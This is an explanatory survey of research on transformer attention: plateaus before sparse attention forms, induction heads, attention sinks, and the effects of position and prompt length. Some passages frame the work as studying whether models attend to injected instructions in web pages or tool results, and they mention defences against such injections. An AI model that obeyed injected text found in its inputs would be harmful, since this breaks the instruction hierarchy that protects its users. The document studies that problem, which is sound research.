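| Time | Weight w | Score gap Δa | Attention α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 4,900 | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |
| 5,100 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.15 |

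Attention barely changes for the first 3,500 units and then grows about tenfold in the last 200. In this approximation the plateau ends at about 1.25·√d·T, or 5,100 units. The jump comes from growth that begins at the first step, not from a change in the model or the data.

After the jump, w overshoots √d, then slowly decreases as α approaches 1. The score gap keeps widening, but more and more slowly, much as the key-query parameters grow in the max-margin results.

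### Repeating the useful token

Real text contains a lot of repetition. An article about one person uses that person's name many times, and some facts appear in thousands of documents. Zucchet and colleagues model these two kinds of repetition separately.

Repetition within a sequence puts the relevant token in B positions instead of one. Uniform attention at the start of training then gives its content a share of B/T, as if the sequence were B times shorter, so T/B replaces T in the formula. With four copies, T/B is 128 and √d·T/B is 1,024. The estimate falls from 16,600 to 512 × ln(819), or about 3,400, which is more than a fourfold drop because the logarithm shrinks too. The fitted law scales with B^−0.99, so its prediction falls from about 5,600 to 1,400.

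For repetition across training examples, they replace the relevant vector with one particular vector in a fraction p of the sequences. The model soon learns the right output for that vector, and this is enough to make attention to its position useful. The extra attention then speeds up learning for every other vector that appears there. In theory, the plateau becomes proportional to

√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

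For d = 64 and p = 0.25, the denominator is about 2.1, so the plateau is less than half as long. The model also leaves the plateau sooner when the test data contain no repetition.

With this second kind of repetition, the model sees the remaining vectors less often and takes longer to finish learning them, so its test loss is lower only for a middle stretch of training. Full transformers can also overfit to the repeated material. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that low diversity makes sparse attention form sooner, but high diversity gives better results if training goes on long enough.

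### From the toy model to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard two-layer transformer, with four heads per layer, on a harder version of the task. The relevant token appeared at a random position in each sequence and was marked by an extra number in its vector. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The plateau lasted about 0.76·d^1.29·T^0.80·B^−0.80 steps, so four copies of the relevant token (B = 4) cut it to about a third of its length with one copy.

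The table compares the exponents. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the quantity doubles the plateau.

| Model | Exponent for dimension d | Exponent for length T |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. It predicts that doubling d lengthens the plateau by a factor of about 1.4, but in the two-layer transformer the factor is 2.4.

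The choice of optimiser made the largest difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), unlike Adam, uses one learning rate for all parameters. On the hardest versions of the task, SGD needed almost 100 times as many steps as Adam. Doubling the length T roughly doubled the plateau under SGD and multiplied it by about 1.5 under Adam. Model size mattered much less. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 per cent and doubling the number of layers by about 4 per cent, although the researchers did not adjust the learning rate for each size.

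Position was easier to learn than content. When the relevant token stayed in the same place throughout training, the exponent for T fell from about 0.6 to 0.3, whether or not the token carried its marker. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the marker gave a weaker signal than the position and that the network ignored it.

### Testing whether attention is the bottleneck

If attention and performance improve together, either could be limiting the other. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this by interfering with attention during training. Their main model has one layer and one attention head, and it must read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It uses linear attention, which has no softmax, so its loss plateau cannot come from the weak training signal that softmax gives at extreme scores.

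Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. The model converged sooner when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by 10 from the start, and much later when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5.

They also copied parts of a fully trained model into a new one and trained the rest from scratch. The loss fell without a significant plateau when the new model started with the trained embeddings, queries and keys, which gave it the right attention pattern from the beginning. The plateau remained when they copied only the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and output layer.

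The toy equations of Zucchet and colleagues give a similar ranking. For T = 512 and d = 64, a model that starts with all its attention on the relevant token takes about 50 units of time to cut the loss to a fifth. One that starts with the right matrix W but uniform attention takes about 500, and one that starts with neither takes more than 5,000. The weights have to change first, but attention accounts for most of the delay.

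### Several heads and several patterns

A language model needs many attention patterns. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) found that attention heads do not divide these patterns up from the start of training. In their main example, each token depends on the 12 before it, in three groups of four. The nearest group has the most influence and the farthest has the least. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by giving one group to each head.

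All three heads began with uniform attention. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

A comparison with separately trained transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens tested whether the model's predictions went through the same stages. The full model's output came closest to that of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The stages were distinct when the groups differed clearly in influence. When all three had equal influence, the model learned one group first and then the other two together.

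The heads change together early in training because they are nearly identical and the same errors drive their updates. For a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that identical heads all converge to the most influential position, each contributing an equal share of the required output. If the heads differ slightly, they stay close to this shared path for a limited time. The guaranteed time grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the size of the initial difference. Exactly identical heads never separate, and in the corresponding experiment the model learned only the first pattern.

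During the later separation, the departing head's values start to change while its attention is still on the old tokens, which adds an error to the output. The other heads develop opposite values that cancel this error, and the correction fades as the departing head's attention moves away. The attention weights alone would not show these changes in values. The same opposing values appeared in a small transformer trained on the original task.

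The model also stopped after fewer stages when the training set was below certain sizes. With 600 training sequences, it concentrated on the two most influential groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to overfit. A pattern that would improve predictions on new data may therefore never form if the training set is too small.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known case of sparse attention that appears suddenly in language models. It continues a sequence by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Odile Marchetti" and "Odile" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Marchetti".

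This takes two attention layers. In the earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector for "Marchetti" includes the information that "Odile" preceded it. In the later layer, the query from the second "Odile" matches keys that contain this information, so the head attends to "Marchetti" and copies it. The pattern does not depend on any particular name, so it also works for pairs of words that never appeared in training.

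Chris Olah first noticed induction heads in a two-layer model, according to a chapter by Bau Lab, a research group that studies how neural networks work internally. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from the AI company Anthropic, first described them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then followed them through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) relied on token frequency and predicted no better when the same pair of tokens had appeared earlier. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the prompt to predict later ones, and the training loss showed a small bump.

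The timing suggested that induction heads cause much of in-context learning. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head, not that the ability arose because the head formed. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which does the earlier layer's job. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition sooner. Olsson and colleagues claimed causal evidence only for small models without feed-forward layers and described their evidence for larger models as correlational.

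### Why induction heads take so long to form

An induction head needs two sparse attention patterns, and neither is much use without the other, which delays their appearance during training. Zucchet and colleagues measured this delay with an associative-recall task, in which the model reads a list of token pairs, such as "Z Y", then one token from the list, and has to output that token's partner. In a four-layer transformer, the training time needed to reach 5 per cent accuracy was proportional to (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25. Doubling the vocabulary multiplied the time by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by 4.8. They suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because each of the two attention patterns adds to it.

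In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar exponent from theory. They simplified a two-layer transformer until 19 numbers could describe its training, and found that only three of these became large. One controls the output, one the later attention layer and one the earlier layer. If training changes only these three, they always develop in that order, and the total time grows with the square of the number of pairs, N.

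The output layer learns first because even uniform attention returns an average that contains the right answer, diluted to about 1/N. The later attention layer depends on a match that the untrained earlier layer supplies only weakly, which dilutes its training signal by a further factor of N, to about 1/N². Once the output and later layers work, the earlier layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly. This may be why Zucchet and colleagues saw both attention patterns appear together in a single jump. The proof assumes zero starting values, exact average gradients and idealised inputs, so the agreement between 2 and 2.25 is encouraging but may be partly luck.

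Repetition shortened the wait in this task too, by a factor of up to four when it occurred within a sequence and up to two when it occurred across examples. Too much repetition taught the model a shortcut, which was to choose the partner that occurs most often in the list. That choice is usually right when the queried token often appears several times, always with the same partner. A model that learned this shortcut did poorly on lists without repetition, though when the training data was heavily repetitive, its accuracy on such lists sometimes began to rise late in training.

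### Checkpoint studies of language models

Later work has changed our understanding of when induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on ordinary web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each. They also used public checkpoints of models with up to 7 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. For every token in the second copy, they measured each head's attention to the token that had followed it in the first copy, so a perfect induction head would score 1.

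The number of training updates before induction heads appeared closely followed this formula:

574,000 / (b^0.37 · c^0.62)

Here b is the number of sequences in each update and c is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts only about 390 updates, but these contain 820 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. The window of a few billion tokens in the 2022 work therefore reflects how those models were trained and is not a fixed property of transformers. (Aoyama and colleagues put that window at 1 to 3 billion tokens, lower than the figure in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.)

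Sequence length affects emergence differently in natural text than in the associative-recall task, where longer lists delayed it. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer sequences of natural text put more tokens into each update and contain more repeated pairs, both of which help, but also make the right token harder to find. In the recall task, longer lists only make the right token harder to find.

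Repetition had a different effect in natural text than in the toy model. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated pairs, induction heads began to form at about the same time but strengthened faster when repetition was more common. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form at all. Their formation also depended on how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. In text generated from natural word-pair statistics, with a tenth of the tokens repeating an earlier one, the heads formed when this happened at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent.

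The jump does not seem to need any special training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in a 100-step window around the transition. This fits the toy model, in which a steady build-up produces the jump, although the masking covered only a short stretch of training.

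What induction heads do is now less certain than when they form. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), cited by Aoyama and colleagues, found that other heads, called function vector heads, do the kind of in-context learning in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. Sudden gains in ability also need not come from sparse attention. Zucchet and colleagues note that simple networks without attention can improve abruptly too, and that reports of emergence in large models often combine the effects of longer training and greater size.

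None of these checkpoint studies tracks attention to injected text. Aoyama and colleagues measure attention between repeated random tokens. Gopalani and Hu examined early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, for repetitive output and nearly parallel internal vectors, but did not look at attention patterns. Few public models have checkpoints early enough for this work. The first OLMo checkpoint that Aoyama and colleagues considered was saved after 4 billion tokens of training, probably too late to show induction heads forming.

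Attention that depends on who wrote a text would probably form later, when developers teach the instruction hierarchy in post-training. The basic induction mechanism matches tokens by what preceded them, whether they came from the user or a web page. If attention heads behave in post-training as they did in Yüksel and colleagues' experiments, and few training examples depend on a text's source, attention patterns that use the source could appear late or not at all.

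## How do position and prompt length shape attention, whatever the text says?

The heads described so far concentrate on tokens that help with a prediction. In trained language models, though, the first token in the prompt often gets the most attention, whatever it is. A token's position and the length of the prompt also change the attention weights. These effects can be mistaken for a response to the content, so anyone who studies attention to an instruction needs to know how large they are.

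### Attention sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common attention sinks are. For each head, the researchers averaged the weight that the tokens of a passage gave to the first token, and counted the head as having a sink if this average was above 0.3. With 64-token passages, 99 per cent of the heads in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B had a sink. The figure was still 91 per cent for passages of random tokens, so a sink does not require meaningful text. It was also 99 per cent for the chat version of the model, so post-training made little difference.

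Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps to see when attention sinks form. The sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. They appeared later and stayed weaker when the learning rate was lower, and they did not form when the training set was too small.

Softmax seems to be a large part of the cause. For most tokens, a head that responds to something specific, such as an earlier mention of a name, has nothing relevant to attend to, but its weights must still sum to 1, so the spare weight has to go somewhere. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which doesn't have this constraint.

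| Parameters | Attention function | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 60 million | Sigmoid | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 60 million | Sigmoid, divided by the sum of the weights | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion | Softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | Sigmoid | 2.46% | 3.10 |

Sinks almost vanished with the plain sigmoid and came back when the researchers forced its weights to sum to 1. The losses barely differed, so models of up to a billion parameters can evidently do without sinks. (Plain sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum before applying the 0.3 threshold.)

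### A place for spare attention

Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token acts as a key bias, a fixed entry that absorbs attention and contributes almost nothing to the output. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is shorter than the others, but it scores high because it points in a similar direction to most queries. Its value vector is small, so even an attention weight of 0.9 adds little to the head's output.

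In one test, every head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The attention sink moved to the extra key in 73 per cent of heads and disappeared from the first token, while the loss hardly changed. When the extra value vector was instead fixed at a length of 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent went back to the first token. The heads evidently needed a place to put weight without changing their output.

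In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest why a deep model would benefit from heads that do almost nothing. Every attention layer averages the vectors of different tokens, and repeated averaging makes them more alike, an effect they call over-mixing. A head that gives nearly all its weight to a sink mixes in very little, so sinks slow over-mixing.

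In one test, researchers changed a single word in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, which software puts at the start of the text. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks (heavy attention on that first token) in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of attention heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the beginning-of-sequence token was 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Small models that the researchers trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many.

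One 120-million-parameter model was trained with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first place. When the token was removed, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 90.84 to 0.05 per cent, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without this fixed token uses whatever token comes first as the sink. About 65 per cent of its heads had sinks with or without the beginning-of-sequence token, and its loss stayed at about 2.7.

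The jump in loss shows that the model depended on the token, but it is weaker evidence that over-mixing was the cause. Removing the token took away the place for spare attention and also gave the model a kind of text it had never been trained on. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had a normal loss without sinks, but this does not refute the over-mixing account, because a sigmoid head can avoid mixing by giving every token a low weight.

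Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that uses a sink as its default. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models cannot avoid sinks in tasks like this, where the model should act only after a trigger.

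### Why the first token

Spare attention could go to any token with a small value vector. The causal mask helps explain why it usually goes to the first token. Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that every later token can attend to the first, while the first can attend only to itself. The first token's vector therefore never takes in information from the rest of the prompt.

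The mask also gives early tokens more indirect influence. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, every head spreads its attention evenly, and we ignore residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output. After one layer, each token supplies a quarter of what the last token has collected. After two layers, the shares from first token to last are 52, 27, 15 and 6 per cent, because the second and third tokens have already mixed in the first.

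Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink to a statistical side effect of this averaging. The average of many independent values varies less than a single value does. With equal weights, the average of 16 values has one-sixteenth of the variance. Only the first token's attention output is not an average, so its vector stands out, and certain feed-forward neurons amplify the difference. The researchers created sinks at chosen positions by changing the attention mask, and also by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector.

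When a text repeats a single token, the average of the values equals any one of them, so only its position distinguishes the first token. Gu and colleagues found that attention sinks disappeared on such texts in Llama and Mistral models, which build position into the query-key scores. In GPT-2 XL, which instead adds a position vector to each token, 62 per cent of heads kept their sink.

Researchers have also tried to move the sink with a fixed token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, it became the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested later positions as well. The fixed token became the sink when it was near the start, but from about the 16th position onwards, the sink returned to the first token. A constant token makes a good store for spare attention, which fits the key-bias account. But the 15 tokens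 before a token in 16th place cannot attend to it, and its vector already contains information from earlier text, which varies between passages. The test does not show which of these disadvantages matters more.

A token doesn't become an attention sink just by being the earliest one visible. Gu and colleagues trained models in which each token could attend to only a limited number of previous tokens. Once the first token was out of range, the earliest token still visible typically did not become a sink in its place.

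The causal mask cannot fully explain sinks, because *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also lists them in BERT, an older language model without such a mask. The explanations mostly address different questions. The fixed sum of the weights creates a need for a sink, deep stacks of layers benefit from one, and the mask makes the first token a convenient choice. Researchers still disagree about the very large numbers that often appear in a sink token's vector. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the token's unusual vector as one step in how the sink forms, but Gu and colleagues found sinks without any such numbers in their models with an extra key.

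Some developers now build the sink into the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. Fu and colleagues describe this term as a virtual sink token.

### Vertical and diagonal lines

Attention weights are often easier to study as a square image, with one row for each attending token and one column for each token it can attend to. A sink then appears as a bright vertical line, because most rows have a large weight in the same column. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MTraining*, describe both vertical and diagonal lines in models they trained on very long texts. A diagonal line means that many tokens each attend to the token the same distance back.

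Li, Zhang and colleagues explain the diagonals by rotary position embedding, a common way to encode word order. It rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. In the dot product of a query at position n with a key at position m, the positions affect the result only through the distance n − m. They prove that the expected score is a sum of sines and cosines of this distance. Since these functions change smoothly, a head that favours a distance of 100 will tend to favour 99 and 101 too, which turns the line into a band. The proof concerns the average over many queries and keys, and for any single pair the content can still outweigh the distance.

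A diagonal attention pattern can also come from content alone. Aoyama and colleagues' test repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens, and a perfect induction head attends 49 places back from every token in the second copy. This produces a clean diagonal even though the head is matching tokens rather than using their positions.

*MTraining* attributes the vertical lines to tokens with unusually long keys. Gu and colleagues found a different cause in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's key is short but aligned with the queries. Length or alignment can produce a high score, so the lines in an image may not all have the same cause.

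The positions of these lines also vary. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the attention the 1,024 largest weights covered in a context of 128,000 tokens, and found that the share varied considerably between texts and between training steps. Attention patterns for the same text changed from one checkpoint of a model to another, and the regions where a single checkpoint concentrated its attention changed with the text. Their training method therefore estimates the important lines again for each input. An attention map of one prompt from one checkpoint can show that such lines exist, but it does not reliably show where they will be in the next prompt.

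### Training on longer texts makes attention sparser

Barbero and colleagues' result on sinks suggests that the length of the training texts affects a model's attention even when the test prompt stays the same. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested this in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained six versions on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same total computation for each. They measured sparsity as the share of attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001, on texts of five lengths from 512 to 8,192 tokens. At every test length, the models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention. Their attention also had lower entropy.

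The measure counts every cell in the square of weights, including the almost half that the causal mask sets to zero. With 8,192 tokens, perfectly even attention would put 99.3 per cent of all cells below 0.001, so that threshold can hardly distinguish sharp attention from diffuse attention. Even attention would put only about 50 per cent of cells below the two lower thresholds, so the results for those thresholds and for entropy are more convincing. Comparing all the models on texts of equal length avoids the usual problem that longer texts look sparser.

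The models' predictions did not consistently improve as sparsity increased. In the table below, perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. A layer counts as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raises the loss by more than 10 per cent.

| Training length (tokens) | Perplexity | Share of useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.51 | 0.69 |
| 512 | 15.71 | 0.75 |
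| 1,024 | 14.77 | 0.75 |
| 2,048 | 14.51 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 14.52 | 0.81 |
| 8,192 | 16.30 | 0.75 |

Attention was sparsest at a training length of 8,192 tokens, but perplexity was worse than at 1,024. Muhtar and colleagues suspect that too much sparsity restricts the model. The 8,192-token model may also have done worse because it had only 1/32 as many updates as the 256-token model, since both were trained with equal computation. Having fewer updates probably does not explain the trend in sparsity, because heads tend to sharpen with more updates.

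Some of the extra sparsity may come from stronger sinks. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token has only 0.1 left for thousands of others, so most of them fall below the thresholds. Neither measure can distinguish such a head from one that has become better at finding relevant tokens.

### Long prompts spread attention out

Muhtar and colleagues suggest that softmax produces more peaked weights over longer sequences. On its own, softmax does the opposite. Suppose one relevant token has a score that is Δ higher than those of n − 1 other tokens, which all score the same. Its attention weight is

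α = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

| Tokens (n) | Weight with a gap of 5 | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 11.5 |

If the relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token, it gets most of the attention among 100 tokens and almost none among 100,000. To keep half the attention, it needs another 2.3 points each time the prompt becomes ten times longer.

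A trained model cannot keep widening the gap between attention scores, because its matrices are fixed and its vocabulary is finite. Barbero and colleagues report that Veličković and others proved that attention therefore cannot stay sharp when a prompt becomes sufficiently longer than the training texts, an effect called dispersion. According to *SharpDraft* (2026), earlier work also found that added tokens can push a head's entropy outside the range that occurred in training. Later layers then receive mixtures they have not learned to handle.

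Dispersion is compatible with the finding that training on longer texts leads to sparser attention. Training can widen the gaps between attention scores to suit the text lengths the model sees. After training, those gaps are limited, so a longer prompt spreads attention across more tokens.

Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, work out what a head computes at the far end of this process. They treat the tokens of the prompt as independent random draws from one distribution and let their number grow while the head stays the same. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, the output for a token z approaches

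Vm + VΓKᵀQz

where V, K and Q are the value, key and query matrices. No individual token of the prompt appears in this formula. The head responds only to the overall statistics of the prompt, and its output is a linear function of z plus a constant. With L tokens, the expected squared difference from this limit is at most a constant times ln L / L^c. The exponent c depends on the head's matrices and on how widely the tokens vary, so some heads may need far more tokens than any real prompt contains.

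In the max-margin results, by contrast, the prompt length is fixed and the scores grow without bound, so one token gets all the weight. Real prompts fall between these two cases. They also violate Boursier and Boyer's assumption that tokens are drawn independently. A 12-token instruction in the middle of a long web page is a cluster of unusual tokens, and a head that scores such tokens far enough above the rest can still pick out the instruction.

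One remedy is to multiply all scores by s·ln n, where s is a constant. In the example above, each competing token's weight relative to the relevant one then becomes n^(−sΔ), so the competitors' combined weight shrinks as the prompt grows if sΔ is above 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes to dispersion the way models fail to find the right document as the collection in the prompt grows, and studies this kind of scaling as a solution. It also considers shortlisting documents before applying softmax.

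The right multiplier depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum, as Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Multiplying by ln n suits the example, in which all competitors are equally far behind. Other score distributions need multipliers that grow like √(ln n) or (ln n)². A multiplier that is too small leaves the top tokens mixed together, and one that is too large puts nearly all the weight on very few of them.

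A whole passage also loses attention as the prompt grows. If all tokens tend to get similar scores, a 200-token system prompt receives 20 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent in a prompt of 20,000. *LaPA²* (2025) calls this attention dilution. The passage's total share still falls in proportion to 1/length even if it has a lasting advantage over the rest, as long as that advantage, measured in average exponentiated score, stays within some limit.

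### The beginning, middle and end of a prompt

Researchers test how well a model uses information in different parts of a prompt by moving the information and checking the answers, because attention weights do not show this directly. In the "lost in the middle" experiments of 2023, models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 answered questions from a set of documents, only one of which was relevant. As *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts, accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. The advantages of the beginning and the end are called primacy and recency, respectively.

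*Mixing Matters* (2026) measures primacy and recency by keeping the same ten documents for each question and moving only the relevant one. Primacy is accuracy with that document at the start minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency is accuracy with it at the end minus accuracy with it in the middle. In a control with a sham relevant document, primacy was close to zero. Shuffling the irrelevant documents changed average accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so a position effect of that size would be weak evidence that the relevant document's position matters.

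The causal mask gives early tokens more indirect influence, and rotary position embedding can favour nearby ones, so together they could produce the advantages of both the beginning and the end of a prompt. An experiment with Dream-7B, a diffusion language model whose tokens can attend in both directions instead of only backwards, supports a role for the mask. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), the model answered perfectly wherever the information appeared in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it did better when the information was close to the answer, but the beginning had no advantage. The test used only 30 examples per position, and Dream-7B differs from ordinary chat models in other ways too.

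More recent chat models still have position effects, which vary a great deal. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school-level maths problems among other text and found that accuracy could drop when the problem was in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. The models could evidently solve the problems and had trouble only with their position.

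At 64,000 tokens, the second copy of the problem restored accuracy less reliably. Of four models with a measurable drop, two recovered to within 2 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, and the other two stayed 10 and 12 points below it. Each condition had only 50 problems, so a single problem accounts for 2 points. The setup resembles the defence that repeats the user's instruction after the data, except that the surrounding text contained no competing instruction.

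Other tests found little effect of position. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered parts of a harmful request through a 16,000-token prompt, and their placement hardly affected the safety of gpt-oss-120b's responses. This test measures a model's willingness to help as well as its ability to find information, so it is not a direct retest of the 2023 result. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias changes with prompt length and task. It also cites a finding that position matters little in realistic document search, where misleading passages can occupy the favoured positions as easily as useful ones.

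A model can use the middle of a prompt poorly without ignoring it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises the idea that developers can safely cut the middle out of a long prompt, because this removes any answer there. An injected instruction may also be less likely to work in the middle of a document, but these results give no reason to treat it as harmless.

### Comparing attention to two parts of a prompt

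Suppose the last row of a head's attention matrix puts 0.80 of its weight on the first token of a prompt, 0.06 on the other 49 tokens of the developer's instruction, 0.12 on a 950-token web page and 0.02 on the closing role tag. The instruction gets more total attention than the web page if the first token is included (0.86 against 0.12), but only half as much if it is excluded. Even without the first token, the instruction gets about ten times as much attention per token.

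| Measure | Instruction | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Share after removing the first token | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average weight per token, without the first | 0.0012 | 0.00013 |

The instruction gets much more total attention than the web page, but nearly all of it goes to the first token, which is a sink. Without that token, the page gets twice as much total attention as the instruction, though each instruction token still gets almost ten times as much as a page token on average. The total is relevant to how much of the head's mixture comes from each passage, while the average per token is a better indicator of which kind of text the head favours. Multiplying the weights by the size of the value vectors would change the comparison again, because a sink's value vector is small.

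Removing the first token may not remove every attention sink. Gu and colleagues note that other researchers have found sinks at full stops and line breaks, with locations that vary between models. Prompt templates contain many such tokens, so a passage with more formatting could attract more attention regardless of its meaning.

Adding text to a prompt lowers the weight of everything already in it. If someone adds 100 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt and the new tokens score like the rest, each original token loses about 9 per cent of its weight. So if attention to the user's instruction falls after someone injects another, the added length alone could be the cause. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison prompt with harmless text of the same length in the same place. It also helps to measure the ratio between two original tokens' weights, which changes only if the added text changes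 their scores, as it can in the upper layers.

The effect of position can be measured with a similar comparison, by moving one passage and keeping everything else the same. Correcting for position afterwards is harder. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates a separate bias curve for each prompt, but as its title indicates, this correction is not enough to rank documents by attention in a single pass.

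In chat prompts, position also correlates with authority. The system prompt nearly always comes first, so it contains the attention sink and can influence the output indirectly through the most later tokens. Tool results often come late and may receive more attention because they are recent. An attention head that gives more weight to the system prompt could be responding to its role tag or only to its position. An experiment can separate these explanations only by changing the role while keeping the words and their position fixed.

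## Does a high attention weight show that the model relies on a token?

A model relies on a part of its prompt only to the extent that its output would change if someone removed, masked or altered that part. Even if a head gives a large weight to an injected phrase after a researcher has ruled out the effects of position and prompt length, the model might produce the same answer without the phrase. An attention weight is an intermediate value in the model's calculation, and researchers have argued since 2019 about how much it can show.

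### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested non-transformer models that classified texts, answered questions and compared pairs of sentences. In most, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a last layer turned the average into a prediction. People often displayed attention weights as a heatmap and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

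If a high attention weight showed that the model relies on a word, the words with the most attention should also matter most on other measures. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by two other measures. The gradient shows how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out is the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

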